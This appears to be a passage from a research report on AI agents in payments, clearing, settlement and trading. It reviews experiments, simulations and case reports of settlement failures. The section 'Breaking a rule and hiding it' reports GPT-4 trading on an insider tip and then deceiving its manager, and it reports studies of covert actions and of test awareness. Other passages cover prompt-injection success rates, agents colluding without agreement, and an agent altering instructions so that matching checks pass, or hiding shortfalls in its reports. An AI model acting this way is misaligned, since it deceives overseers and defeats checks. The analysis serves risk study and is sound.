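The custodian's repair agent would leave a similar gap. If six reviewers worked through the queue by hand at two repairs a minute, the backlog would grow by 38 instructions a minute and reach 2,280 after an hour. Each unrepaired instruction could become a failed settlement.

Cecchetti and colleagues discuss complete reliance on AI as a potential problem rather than a current one, but they also describe people gradually losing skills as they hand over tasks. Firms already depend on conventional software, and no large custodian could settle a day's trades on paper, but engineers can usually restore a program's previous version. The Financial Stability Board warns that this can be challenging or impossible with some AI systems.

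Davidovic and Tourpe warn that a badly designed kill switch could become a single point of failure, or let an attacker stop payments by triggering it. They favour graduated responses over abrupt shutdown. For example, a firm might stop its agent from releasing new instructions but let it keep preparing them for people to approve. This helps only if the firm still has enough people who know how to judge the instructions.

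### Many agents, each within its limits

So far the trouble has started with one firm's agent. Similar agents at many firms could also cause trouble together, even if each does its job properly.

Suppose banks A, B and C owe money in a circle: A must pay B $100 million, B must pay C the same, and C must pay A. Each has $30 million in its account at the central bank. Borrowing costs money, so each bank's agent waits for incoming funds before it pays, and no payment is made. If A borrowed $70 million for a few minutes, it could pay B, B could pay C, C could pay A, and A could repay the loan. Human treasurers can get stuck in the same way, but they can also phone each other. Some settlement systems search for circles like this and settle the payments together. They can search only the payments that banks have submitted, so they can't find the circle if an agent holds a payment back inside its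 own bank.

Sales of collateral can build up in a similar way. Suppose twenty clearing members have agents that may each sell up to $100 million of a certain bond a day. Prices fall, the clearing house calls for more margin, and each agent sells $50 million of the bond, half its daily limit, to raise cash. If every $200 million of sales lowers the price by 1 per cent, the combined $1 billion of sales lowers it by 5 per cent. Members that had posted the bond as collateral now have less than they need, so the clearing house calls for more margin again, and each agent can still sell another $50 million that day.

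Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, sets out a model of markets in which many firms use agents. It measures how alike the firms behave by *ρ*, the average correlation between the actions of each pair of firms. In the model, *ρ* rises when agents respond to the same signals at the same speed or depend on the same suppliers, and falls when their models and data differ. The model concerns trading, but the statistics apply equally to payments. If *N* banks each have cash needs that vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, the standard deviation of their total need is

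*σ* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*).

With 20 banks and a *σ* of $100 million, the total varies by about $450 million if the banks' needs are uncorrelated and by about $1.45 billion if their average correlation is 0.5. No bank would see this difference in its own figures, because its needs vary by $100 million in both cases.

Davidovic and Tourpe expect the same effect in payments, where agents that time their payments in similar ways could increase the demand for cash during the day and strain settlement capacity. Neither work measures how strong the effect would be. In the market model, systemic risk rises disproportionately when autonomy and shared infrastructure grow faster than supervision. Gong describes the model as uncalibrated, so this is a hypothesis about direction. Estimates of *ρ* have to come from experiments.

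Herding may be less of a risk in trading. OSFI reports that participants in the Canadian workshop said financial institutions there had built their own trading models and that existing controls made herding less likely. A trading firm makes money by doing something its rivals don't. A bank gains much less from timing its payments in an original way, so it may buy the same product as everyone else. If so, diversity among trading agents is weak evidence of diversity among the agents that handle cash and collateral.

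### What the infrastructure would stop

The strongest reply to these arguments is that an agent can only submit what the infrastructure accepts. It cannot deliver shares that aren't in the account, exceed the bank's limits in the settlement system, or complete a matched settlement without a corresponding instruction from the other side. If a firm fails anyway, margin and the default fund absorb losses, and the central bank can lend to solvent firms that are short of cash.

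In Davidovic and Tourpe's proposed design, agents work out what to do, fixed rules determine whether the instruction may proceed, and the settlement system carries it out without reinterpreting it. Cecchetti and colleagues also give the reply some support. They conclude that the tools authorities already use against systemic risk, including margins and circuit breakers, are sufficient for AI, subject to refinements.

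The reply is largely right about ordinary errors. If the repair agent invents an account number or gets a quantity wrong at random, the instruction will usually fail to match, and the bank will have time to correct it. But matching tests whether two firms' instructions agree, and the agent's job is to make them agree. When it copies the broker's 10,000 shares, it removes the discrepancy that would have stopped the transfer. The depository also has no reason to object when the agent cancels an unmatched instruction, because firms are entitled to cancel them.

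Repeated attempts weaken the checks further. In Davidovic and Tourpe's design, an instruction that breaks the rules can go back to the agent for revision. This is sensible when the agent has left out a field, but it also allows the agent to keep submitting faulty versions. If the rules have an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each faulty version, and the agent submits 50 of them, at least one will get through about 40 per cent of the time. Real checks are less random than this. A check that tests for exactly the right thing will stop every faulty version, but if it tests only for something close, repeated attempts give the agent a chance to find one that passes.

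The infrastructure does little about permissions that have accumulated inside a firm. A depository checks that an instruction comes from an authorised participant. In the bond sale, it sees a bank's instruction to sell, but it can't see the chain of requests that led to it or that the bank's repair agent was only supposed to correct account numbers.

The settlement system only partly protects a bank when wrong instructions go out quickly. Its caps limit how far a bank's payments can exceed its resources, but they have to be large enough for the bank's whole business, so $60 million of wrong instructions could easily stay under them. Finality protects everyone else but makes the bank's own position worse, because the bank can't reverse a payment once it has settled.

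The reply is stronger against approval by habit. A tired reviewer at the custodian doesn't affect the counterparty's record, so matching can catch what the reviewer missed. This protection is weaker if the counterparty also uses an agent and its reviewer also approves nearly everything.

The reply is strongest when an agent reports on its own activity. The depository and the clearing house keep their own records of what each member holds and owes, and the agent cannot alter them. If statements from those records go directly to bank staff who don't rely on the agent, the staff will find any missing shares, usually by the next morning. This exposes the false report, but often too late to stop the transfer it concealed.

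The infrastructure offers a firm the least help when the firm depends on its agent. It must receive instructions and collateral by a deadline, whatever has happened to the agent. If the clearing member in the example misses its margin call, the default fund exists to protect the clearing house and the other members, and the firm itself may not survive.

Margin calls protect the clearing house, but when many agents act alike, the calls can add to the trouble by prompting them all to sell. The cover-2 standard prepares a clearing house for the default of two large member groups, not for twenty solvent members selling the same bond in the same hour. A central bank could steady the price by buying the bond. It could also lend A the $70 million that would get the circle of payments moving, provided A's agent was allowed to borrow it.

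## Experiments and simulations with agents that pay and trade

A bank's cash manager would decide whether to borrow that $70 million. This person chooses how much money the bank keeps available in the payment system and which payments go out first. Researchers have tried giving this job to a language model. Others have simulated markets and payment systems in which many agents act at once. Nearly all of this work concerns payments and trading, and none of the experiments below let an agent send an instruction to a real clearing house or depository.

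### A language model as cash manager

Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, through the ordinary ChatGPT website. They did not train it in payments or connect it to a payment system. In each test, they used a short prompt to tell the model to pretend to be a cash manager, describe the bank's position and ask what it would do.

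In the simplest test, the bank has $10 available and two $1 payments waiting, and there is a 50 per cent chance that an urgent $10 payment will arrive in the next period. The model held back both small payments in all ten runs. It gave the same answer when the amounts were in billions, and when the prompt called the large payment "important" or "time-sensitive" instead of urgent. Aldasoro and Desai then lowered the chance of the urgent payment. The model still held back the small payments in all ten runs at 0.5 per cent, and in seven of ten at 0.1 per cent.

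They treat this as a sign of prudence, which is fair at 50 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, waiting makes sense only if delaying the urgent payment would cost over a thousand times as much as delaying the two small ones. The prompt gave no costs, so we can't say the model was wrong, but it seems to have relied more on a rule of thumb about keeping cash for emergencies than on the odds. The rule can also hurt other banks, because Banks A, B and C could get stuck in their circle of payments if all three agents are careful.

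In the second test, the bank again has $10, with payments of $1 and $2 waiting. It has a 90 per cent chance of receiving $2 in the same period, and a 50 per cent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the next. The model sent the $1 payment and held the $2 payment in nine of ten runs, which the table of results records as consistency. Aldasoro and Desai call this choice "not fully optimal". Sending the $2 payment instead would clear twice as much of the queue at the same risk. If the $2 arrives, the bank has $11 after sending $1, or $10 after sending $2, and either amount covers the urgent payment. If the $2 doesn't arrive, the bank can't cover the urgent payment in either case.

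In the third test, the model decides how much money the bank should set aside before the day starts, at a cost of 1.5 per cent. A $5 payment is due in the first period, and an urgent $10 payment has a 90 per cent chance of arriving in the second. In each period the bank has a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5. Delay costs 1 per cent on the first payment and 1.5 per cent on the second, and the bank must borrow at a higher rate to cover any shortage in the third period. The model set aside $5 in eight of ten runs and more in the other two.

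The usual answer, setting aside $5, was right in this case. If the later borrowing rate is 2 per cent, setting aside $5 has an expected cost of about 8 cents, compared with 15 cents for setting aside $10 and 23 cents for setting aside nothing. The borrowing rate would have to exceed 80 per cent for $10 to be the better choice. The two runs that gave a different answer wasted a little money but did not put a payment at risk.

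Ten runs are also very few. Even if a model gives the same answer in all ten, it could still give a different answer up to 26 per cent of the time, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A bank that makes thousands of payments a day would need a much tighter bound.

Aldasoro and Desai also tried ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a web browser. They gave it an online form with multiple-choice questions about cash management. One question described several $50 million transfers from a client whose payments are usually between $1 million and $5 million, and asked whether to process, defer, verify or flag them. The agent completed the form without help and tended to ask for a person when a payment looked suspicious. This is encouraging, but the form listed the cautious options. An agent working through a real queue would have to decide to stop without being prompted, perhaps five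 minutes before the system closes.

The tests therefore support the modest conclusion that a general-purpose model can give sensible advice on small, clearly described problems. According to the working paper, the agent "closely replicates key prudential cash-management practices". The abstract of the later journal version fits the evidence better. In it, Aldasoro and Desai write that the agent's recommendations are "broadly consistent" with such practices and that models "may assist" with routine decisions.

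In a policy brief on the same experiments, Aldasoro and Desai recommend starting with low-risk work, such as queues of non-urgent payments, and keeping people in the loop. They also ask for rigorous testing, audit logs, protection against cyber attacks and fallback procedures. Their own tests included only one bank, so they want banks and operators to run simulations with many agents before agents spread across a whole payment system.

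### Programs that learn how much money to hold

Simulations with several banks predate language models. Most use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually favours those that scored well.

Castro, Desai and colleagues at the Bank of Canada used reinforcement learning to study how much money banks commit at the start of the day (*Estimating policy functions in payments systems using reinforcement learning*, 2021). Committing money is costly, but committing too little delays payments. In a simplified system with two banks, each run by a program, both programs learned the policy that minimised the cost of processing their own payments. In more complex settings, where no formula gives the best policy, both still learned to reduce their costs of holding money.

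The result shows that a program can learn this job by trial and error, but not that the payment system would work better if every bank used one. Each program minimised its own costs, and part of the cost of a late payment falls on the bank waiting for it. Aldasoro and Desai cite earlier theory in which two banks can settle into more than one stable pattern of payment, depending on what liquidity and delay cost them. Both may pay early, so that each bank's payment helps to fund the other's, or both may wait because neither gains by going first. A learning program might end up in either pattern.

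*A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007) describes banks that learn how much money to commit while the other banks are learning too, so each bank's best choice keeps changing. When an operational incident hits a random bank, the others would generally have preferred to commit more money had they known about it, except when delay costs are very low or very high.

If a bank uses a kill switch to turn off its payment agent and has no replacement ready, it may go on receiving money while sending none. To the other banks, this looks like any other outage, and they may run short of cash because of a safety measure they don't control.

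These learning programs are not AI agents in the sense used here, because they choose numbers within a fixed set of actions and can't read an email or decide to amend an instruction. They can show how banks' incentives interact, but not what a language model would do with access to a bank's systems.

### Fifteen designs for trading agents

The most detailed evidence on groups of agents comes from trading. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) first examined published designs for trading agents built on language models. From 127 papers, they kept 15 that described a distinct agent in enough detail to rate. In many of these designs, several copies of a model play different roles. One copy might summarise the news, another produce arguments for caution, and a third decide what to buy or sell.

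Two reviewers rated each design on nine measures, four for coping with a crash and five for resisting attack. No design earned full credit on any of the crash measures, and 39 of the 60 ratings on those measures were zero. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without first waiting for the language model to respond. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration.

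A zero means only that a paper doesn't describe a control, so a working system may still have it. The ratings also involve judgement, and when Wang and Saxena had a language model rate the same papers, its ratings differed from the human ones 53 per cent of the time. The broad finding that academic designs neglect emergency controls is more reliable than any single rating.

Wang and Saxena checked the code of the seven designs that have published it. None enforces a limit on losses or positions outside the language model. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss (an order that sells once the price falls to a set level), but its code has neither. Two of the releases run code written by the model directly on the user's computer. Besides causing a bad trade, a malicious news item could lead the model to write harmful code, which the computer would then run.

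However, none of the seven contains code to send orders to a broker. They are research prototypes that produce decisions or test strategies on past prices, so they have less need of trading limits. The danger is that somebody connects one to a brokerage account and assumes the code includes the controls described in the paper. The broker's limits would still apply, but they protect the broker and may be far too loose for a customer with $30,000.

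### What three models do with false news

Wang and Saxena then tested how three current models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, trade a single position. Each model saw 108 market snapshots three times. Every snapshot gave recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and half also included an unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77 per cent of the time. When they sold, all three nearly always sold the whole holding. Without the report they behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek usually held, but it sold 89 per cent of the time when the price had dropped 6 per cent in five minutes and the position was already losing money. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold.

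They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time on the fake press release that cut $2.2 billion from the value of Emulex, a US technology company, in 2000. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on two other hoaxes, a false tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold at least 90 per cent of the time on both.

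Gemini sold in only 28 per cent of decisions when the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96 per cent when it said "the President" instead. When the tweet named Obama, most of Gemini's replies identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. The model seems to have remembered the event rather than judged the claim. A test built from famous hoaxes will therefore overstate how well a model handles a new one.

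The models in these tests were asked for one order (buy, sell or hold) and couldn't look for a second source, as a trading agent with a web browser could. But adding analysts' summaries and a risk manager's call for caution to the prompt made little difference to how often Luna and DeepSeek sold on bad news.

### Four hundred agents and one headline

One investor selling 300 shares has little effect on a market, so Wang and Saxena tested the effect of many by putting the measured decisions into a simulated market for a single stock worth exactly $100 a share. The simulation runs for an hour in one-second steps. Each agent manages 300 shares and decides every 240 seconds, at staggered times. Other traders, called value traders, buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above.

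The false report reaches most of the agents ten minutes into the hour. With no agents in the market, the report lowers the price by 0.1 per cent. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the price falls at least 5 per cent in 92 per cent of runs. With 300 or more agents, it falls that far in every run with all three models. With 400 agents, the deepest fall averages about 9.6 per cent, and the price recovers within minutes as the value traders buy.

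The speed of selling explains most of this. For every dollar by which the price is below $100, the value traders buy 80 shares a second. The price therefore stops falling roughly where their buying matches the selling:

fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second ÷ 80.

A programme that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which lowers the price by $2.50. In the simulation, the price falls by 2.6 per cent. If 400 agents hold 120,000 shares between them and the report reaches 14 in 15 of them, those agents sell 112,000 shares in about four minutes, or 467 a second. They sell fewer shares than the programme but sell them faster, so the price falls further, by $5.80.

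The rest of the 9.6 per cent comes mainly from two other assumptions. First, the simulation increases the effect of each share sold on the price by up to five times when prices are volatile, so an order to sell 300 shares, which lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market, can lower it by 60 cents. Second, each agent sells its whole position in one order, so a few orders that happen to arrive together can lower the price by several dollars before the value traders respond.

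The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If each agent splits its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer cause a crash in any run, though 400 still do in every run. If the agents decide at different intervals, between one and ten minutes, 400 cause a crash in only 13 per cent of runs, and a crash becomes nearly certain only with 600. This is probably the more realistic case, since real agents don't share a decision cycle. Replacing the single prompt with five types of investor also helps at first, because some of them keep their shares, but 400 DeepSeek agents still crash the market every time.

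The agents can also worsen a crash they did not start. Wang and Saxena simulated a sale of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which roughly reproduces the size of the 2010 crash. That sale alone lowers the price by 9.2 per cent. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the price falls by 17.3 per cent, because DeepSeek tends to sell once a falling price has put its position at a loss. With 400 Gemini agents the fall is 10.8 per cent, and with Luna it stays at 9.2 per cent.

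The 17.3 per cent fall describes the worst of the three models. DeepSeek's behaviour in each market state is also based on only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall was mostly between 15.8 and 18.1 per cent, so that figure is fairly stable. The results for Gemini are less stable. After the smaller sale programme, 800 Gemini agents caused a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs, depending on which of Gemini's answers the resampling picked.

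The 400 agents hold $12 million of shares, and the simulated share is thinly traded. In a market ten times deeper, it takes about ten times as many agents to cause the same crash. At five times the depth, 1,500 agents are enough. Wang and Saxena compare this number with the 150,000 agentic accounts at Robinhood, of which it is one per cent. Those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and act on the same model's decisions within a few minutes, which could happen with a popular share and a popular product. Such a crash is much less likely in a large company's shares, because the simulation leaves out the market makers, index funds and many other traders who are ready to buy them.

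In the run that Wang and Saxena describe in detail, the price doesn't move until the orders begin to arrive, four minutes after the report. All the orders arrive within about four more minutes, so a supervisor who notices the falling price and needs five minutes to decide and act will stop almost none of them.

### Which controls worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls in the agents' own software. An automatic halt blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without input from the language model. Hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent of a full position. A corroboration rule makes an agent ignore a headline until a second source confirms it. They also simulated the trading pause that US exchanges apply to shares in large companies.

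The table shows the average deepest fall, in per cent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False report | Sale programme | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no control | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Exchange pause | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |
| Corroboration | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Hard limits | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic halt | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

The exchange pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with the false report. Trading pauses only if, for 15 seconds, the price stays 5 per cent away from its average over the previous five minutes. When a fall is spread over four minutes, the average falls too. The pause did start in the faster outside crash, usually twice, and removed about half of the damage the agents added.

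Corroboration works perfectly against the false report because the simulation assumes that no second source carries it. In practice, one outlet may copy another. If this fools half of the agents, the simulated market still crashes in 88 per cent of runs. All four historical hoaxes also came through channels that looked respectable.

Hard limits stop the agents from deepening the outside crash, but they do less against the false report, since an agent can sell everything before it has lost anything. In the main simulation, an agent that reaches its limit stops trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced this with a stop-loss at the same 3 per cent, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each round of forced sales lowered the price enough to trigger the next.

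The automatic halt did best overall, and together with the hard limits it removed nearly all of the agents' effect. But in an hour with no shock, 400 Gemini agents triggered the halt 2.4 times on average by their own trading, and DeepSeek agents 0.6 times. A firm can loosen the threshold to reduce false alarms, which in the simulation reduced protection only a little.

These results are for a market where every agent has the controls. A single careful broker would stop its own customers from selling at the bottom, but it couldn't stop the crash if most agents belonged to other firms. The comparison is still a useful guide to where to put the controls, because the ones that worked against falling prices used prices and positions from the broker, and nothing the language model wrote could change them.

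### Collusion without an agreement

In these simulations, the agents do harm because they act alike. Trading programs can also do harm by learning to compete less aggressively with one another.

Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and that every 100 shares they buy raises the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to $106.67, and each makes about $1,110. If they hold back and buy 250 each, the price rises only to $105, and each makes $1,250. But either could then make about $1,400 at the other's expense by secretly buying 375, so they will keep holding back only if cheating has consequences for the cheater.

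Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated informed traders that use reinforcement learning. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, and they earned more as a result. Prices became less informative, and the market became less liquid.

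The programs reached this outcome in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, they learned to punish heavy trading. If the price moved so far that somebody must have traded heavily, they all went back to trading heavily for a while, which made cheating unprofitable. When there was a lot of random trading, the restraint came from a learning error. A program would try a large trade, lose money through bad luck, and permanently stop making large trades. If all the programs make this error, they all profit from the resulting restraint.

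There are good reasons to doubt that real markets work like this. The programs learn over a very large number of rounds under rules that never change, and a real market would probably change before they finished learning. The simulated market also has only a few informed traders, which all learn in the same way. In a real market, a newcomer with a different method could take the profits they leave behind. The learning error might also disappear with a better algorithm, since a firm that loses money by avoiding large trades has good reason to retest them.

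Language models weaken the first objection because they are already trained when they are deployed. Wang and Saxena cite work in which pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. This evidence is only suggestive, because setting a shop's prices is simpler than trading on private information.

If such collusion occurred, supervisors would struggle to find it, because the firms would exchange no messages and each firm's records would show a program that trades moderately and makes money. Neither the firm's managers nor its broker would have any reason to stop the program. The time until somebody notices, *n* in the earlier inequality, could be years.

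### Breaking a rule and hiding it

An agent might also break a rule and conceal the breach. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on this, which is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4 played a trader at a simulated firm that was doing badly, and a colleague passed it a tip about a coming merger. Although it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, GPT-4 usually traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade.

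The experiment with GPT-4 showed that a model could deceive its user without being told to. But it was designed to pressure and tempt the model, so the rate of cheating is weak evidence of how GPT-4 would behave in ordinary work, and even weaker evidence about models released three years later.

Later tests suggest that training can make such behaviour much rarer. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured how often models took covert actions, such as hiding information or breaking a rule without saying so. They trained o3, the model that Aldasoro and Desai used as a cash manager, to read and reason about a set of rules against such actions. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across a range of test situations. Part of that fall may have come from the model recognising that it was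 being tested, so the reduction could be smaller when an agent settles real payments. The tests also covered many kinds of task, so neither percentage is an estimate for a trading desk.

Newer models are still vulnerable to a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. This vulnerability doesn't depend on the model's own tendencies. Wang and Saxena report that in LivePI, a test of general-purpose agents, such attacks succeeded in 10.7 per cent of cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2 per cent against GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In separate tests, attacks adapted to get past defences succeeded far more often, including in 63.3 per cent of cases against GPT-5.4.

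For a settlement desk, these may be the more worrying numbers. An agent that repairs instructions has to read emails from outside the bank, and an attacker needs only one email to work. None of the tests let an agent amend a settlement instruction, and a bank's filters and permissions should lower the rates. But if a firm relies on the model to recognise malicious emails, the model will miss at least one in ten.

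### What carries over to clearing and settlement

A clearing member has to decide how much cash and collateral to keep ready for margin calls, much as a cash manager weighs holding idle money against running short. The o3 tests and the Bank of Canada's learning programs are therefore reasonable evidence that software can help forecast the amount needed, but they don't show that it should also choose whose securities to pledge.

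The trading simulation is relevant to clearing mainly because of the losses it produces. With 400 agents and the false report, investors lose 5.2 per cent of their holdings, about $1,560 each and $620,000 in total, which is too little for any clearing house to notice. A crash in many large shares at once would bring large margin calls, but Wang and Saxena simulated only one share.

The most successful control in these experiments, freezing the agent, doesn't carry over easily to clearing. A trading agent frozen for ten minutes misses a few trades, but freezing a collateral agent could make a clearing member miss a margin call, as in the earlier example. A person or another system would need to take over the frozen agent's work and finish it in time, and no experiment here has tested such a handover.

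Their method, however, would transfer well to settlement. They measured what models do with one position and then put those decisions into a simulated market. A custodian could apply the same method to its queue of unmatched instructions. It already has thousands of past cases and knows how most of them ended. It could give an agent each case as it stood at the time and record whether the agent found the right quantity, asked for help, cancelled the instruction, or copied the other side's figures. It could repeat the cases with the deadline an hour away and then five minutes away, to see whether the agent takes more shortcuts. Running the agent's decisions through a simulated depository would then show how many of the wrong instructions matched, and how many became final before a reviewer reached them.

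Such a test would need far more than ten runs. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent gets fewer than one repair in 1,000 wrong, a bank would need to see it handle about 3,000 cases without an error. Even then, at 40 repairs a minute, the agent could make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour day. The cases would also have to differ from one another, because running one case 3,000 times shows only how consistent the agent is. A model can consistently give the weaker answer, as the second cash-management test shows.

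Past cases are also limited because the firm on the other side was probably using people, and only a simulation with several agents could address that. Suppose one firm's instruction is for 1,000 shares and the other's is for 10,000, and both firms give the mismatch to agents that try to fix it by copying the other side. The first agent changes its figure to 10,000 while the second changes its own to 1,000. The instructions still don't match, so both agents try again.

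## Case reports: automated trading and settlement that went wrong

Reports on past failures in trading and settlement record how long people took to notice a fault, understand it and fix it. A simulated depository can't show this, because it has no staff who misjudge alarms or need sleep. The failures described here came from conventional software and human error, not AI agents. But a bank's agent would work with the same systems, deadlines and staff, so the cases are good evidence of the difficulties its supervisors would face.

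### Bank of New York, November 1985

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the big Wall Street brokers. It received bonds from sellers and passed them on to buyers through Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's electronic transfer system. Fedwire took money from the bank's account whenever bonds arrived and put money back when the bank sent them on. The account was often overdrawn during the day, but usually only briefly.

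On Wednesday 20 November the bank handled a record number of transfers. Its recently installed software had a flaw that made it fail at 32,000 transactions, a number the bank reached that day (Ennis and Price 2015, *Discount Window Lending*). The failure damaged the database that showed where each bond should go. On Thursday bonds kept arriving and Fedwire kept taking money from the bank for them, but the bank couldn't send them on.

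The New York Fed took hours to learn how serious the problem was. Early on Thursday the bank said it was still finishing the previous day's work, which sounded routine. The New York Fed heard about a software problem at about 11:30, but it did not learn until the afternoon that the bank could not redeliver bonds. By 14:15 the overdraft had passed $20 billion, and the bank expected to be working again by early evening. At 20:30 the bank was processing only a trickle of transactions, and the overdraft was nearly $30 billion.

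The New York Fed kept Fedwire open into the night to give the bank time to borrow in the market and redeliver what it could. At 02:15 it lent the bank $22.6 billion, the largest such loan up to then and one and a half times the bank's assets. The bank had also miscalculated its position, which left its account another $1 billion short. On Friday the overdraft started growing again, and for about an hour and a half the New York Fed stopped accepting bonds for the bank's account. Later that day the bank fixed its computers and repaid the money.

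The central bank risked little, because it held the bonds as security. Volcker (1985), testifying to Congress as the Federal Reserve's chairman in *Statement by Paul A. Volcker*, said that the Bank of New York had to finance some $25 billion of securities overnight without earning interest on them. At the loan's rate of 7.5 per cent, one night's interest on $22.6 billion comes to about $4.7 million, which is small for a failure of this size. The rate was lower than banks were charging one another, so the loan carried a subsidy. Volcker testified that other transactions had cancelled out the subsidy only by luck, and he suggested a penalty rate for such loans.

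Ennis and Price worry that banks that expect a rescue will spend less on preventing failures. They also doubt the failure would have harmed innocent outsiders, since everyone in the clearing chain had chosen their partners by contract. Volcker thought refusing the loan would have left other banks short of cash and could have caused a chain reaction of losses. Friday's events give his view some support, because the brief refusal to accept bonds made some other firms less willing or able to transfer securities among themselves.

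A kill switch would not have helped, because the fault was that the bank had stopped sending bonds. It would not have helped with the collateral agent either, which its firm could not risk switching off.

### ASX, December 2024

ASX, the Australian exchange operator, settles share trades in a single batch each business day through a system called CHESS. On Friday 20 December 2024 the batch began as usual at about 11:30, and ASX's monitoring raised an alert at 11:32. The batch did not settle until 13:08 on Monday. This was the first time ASX had had to move a whole batch to another day.

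ASX's *CHESS Batch Settlement Incident Review* (2025) traces the fault to 2014, when ASX introduced a service for buying managed funds. CHESS reserves memory in blocks called pages, and it calculated how many it needed from the number of authorised users plus a buffer. Each fund with trades to settle also needed a place in that memory, but nobody changed the calculation.

If each page held ten records and there were no buffer, CHESS would reserve five pages for 41 users, leaving nine places for funds. If one user left, it would reserve four pages for the remaining 40, leaving no room for funds. Something like this happened in December 2024, when ASX removed a user and the system reserved one page fewer. CHESS had run successfully with many more users, so a test with a larger number might well have passed.

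ASX detected the failure within minutes but needed 47 hours to find its cause. At 12:07 its staff rated the incident level 3 on a scale where 1 is the most severe, and at 12:49 they raised it to level 2. Members of the crisis management team decided at 12:55 that the team did not need to meet. It first met at 16:30 on Saturday, according to ASIC's *Inquiry into the ASX Group* (2026), a panel's report for Australia's securities regulator.

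The money for the batch moves through a Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) system that normally stops accepting it at 16:30. ASX obtained extensions of this deadline to 17:30 and then 18:00. At 17:55 it announced that it would settle on Monday instead. At 18:31 its engineers found a possible workaround, which they still had to test.

Only one core engineering team was working on the problem, and the investigation stopped for four hours on Saturday morning while the team took a break. The RBA's *Out-of-cycle assessment of ASX Clear Pty Ltd and ASX Settlement Pty Ltd* (2025) criticises ASX for waiting 28 hours before seeking more outside help. The right specialist, who had helped develop CHESS in the 1990s, became available about 41 hours after the alert. The engineers identified the cause at 10:30 on Sunday and installed a fix that afternoon.

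No shares or money went to the wrong place. ASX cancelled Friday's instructions and rescheduled them for Monday, which it could do because none of them had settled. Because of the delay, ASX did not return margin on Friday as it normally would, and its next margin calculation covered three days of unsettled trades instead of two. The delay also put some firms under pressure for cash and prevented some companies from completing plans to raise capital. ASX later waived its penalties for failed settlements for the rest of December and set aside A$1 million in rebates.

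ASX describes rescheduling as standard CHESS functionality and says it completed the rescheduling "without incident". The RBA points out that ASX had not regularly tested the procedure with the firms that use CHESS, and that it had contingency arrangements for only one of the seven steps of batch settlement. The RBA's standards require critical systems to be designed to resume within two hours and to complete settlement by the end of the day. The RBA rated ASX "not observed" for operational risk. The RBA has the better argument, because a procedure that works once on a quiet weekend before Christmas may not work in a crisis.

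About six months later, ASX set 15:30 as the time to decide whether to postpone a batch. This is a simple way to counter the temptation to spend another half hour looking for a fix. But it doesn't increase the number of people who understand the system, and ASX will need such people for some time. ASIC's *MIU* (2026), a regulatory newsletter, gives 2029 as the expected date for replacing the settlement part of CHESS.

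### Citigroup, April 2024

Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion in April 2024 when it meant to credit $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, based their report on an internal account and people familiar with the error. The problem began in mid-March, when a sanctions filter blocked four payments to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared the payments, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen was pre-filled with 15 zeros, and the employee did not delete them.

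A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, missed the error too. The bank processed the credit at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances ninety minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. No money left the bank.

In *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), a spokesperson says that a payment of this size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any money leaving. This is plausible for an amount about 540 times the bank's market value, but it is reassuring only about amounts that absurd. If the error had turned $280 into $280,000, the payment would have looked possible and the balances less odd. An internal report seen by Gandel and Franklin listed ten errors of $1 billion or more that the bank recovered in 2024, and 13 the year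 before.

Two people looked at the entry and passed it. A third caught the error by looking at the balances the entry had changed. The case shows that approval can fail, but it is not evidence of automation bias, because the checker was reviewing a colleague's work.

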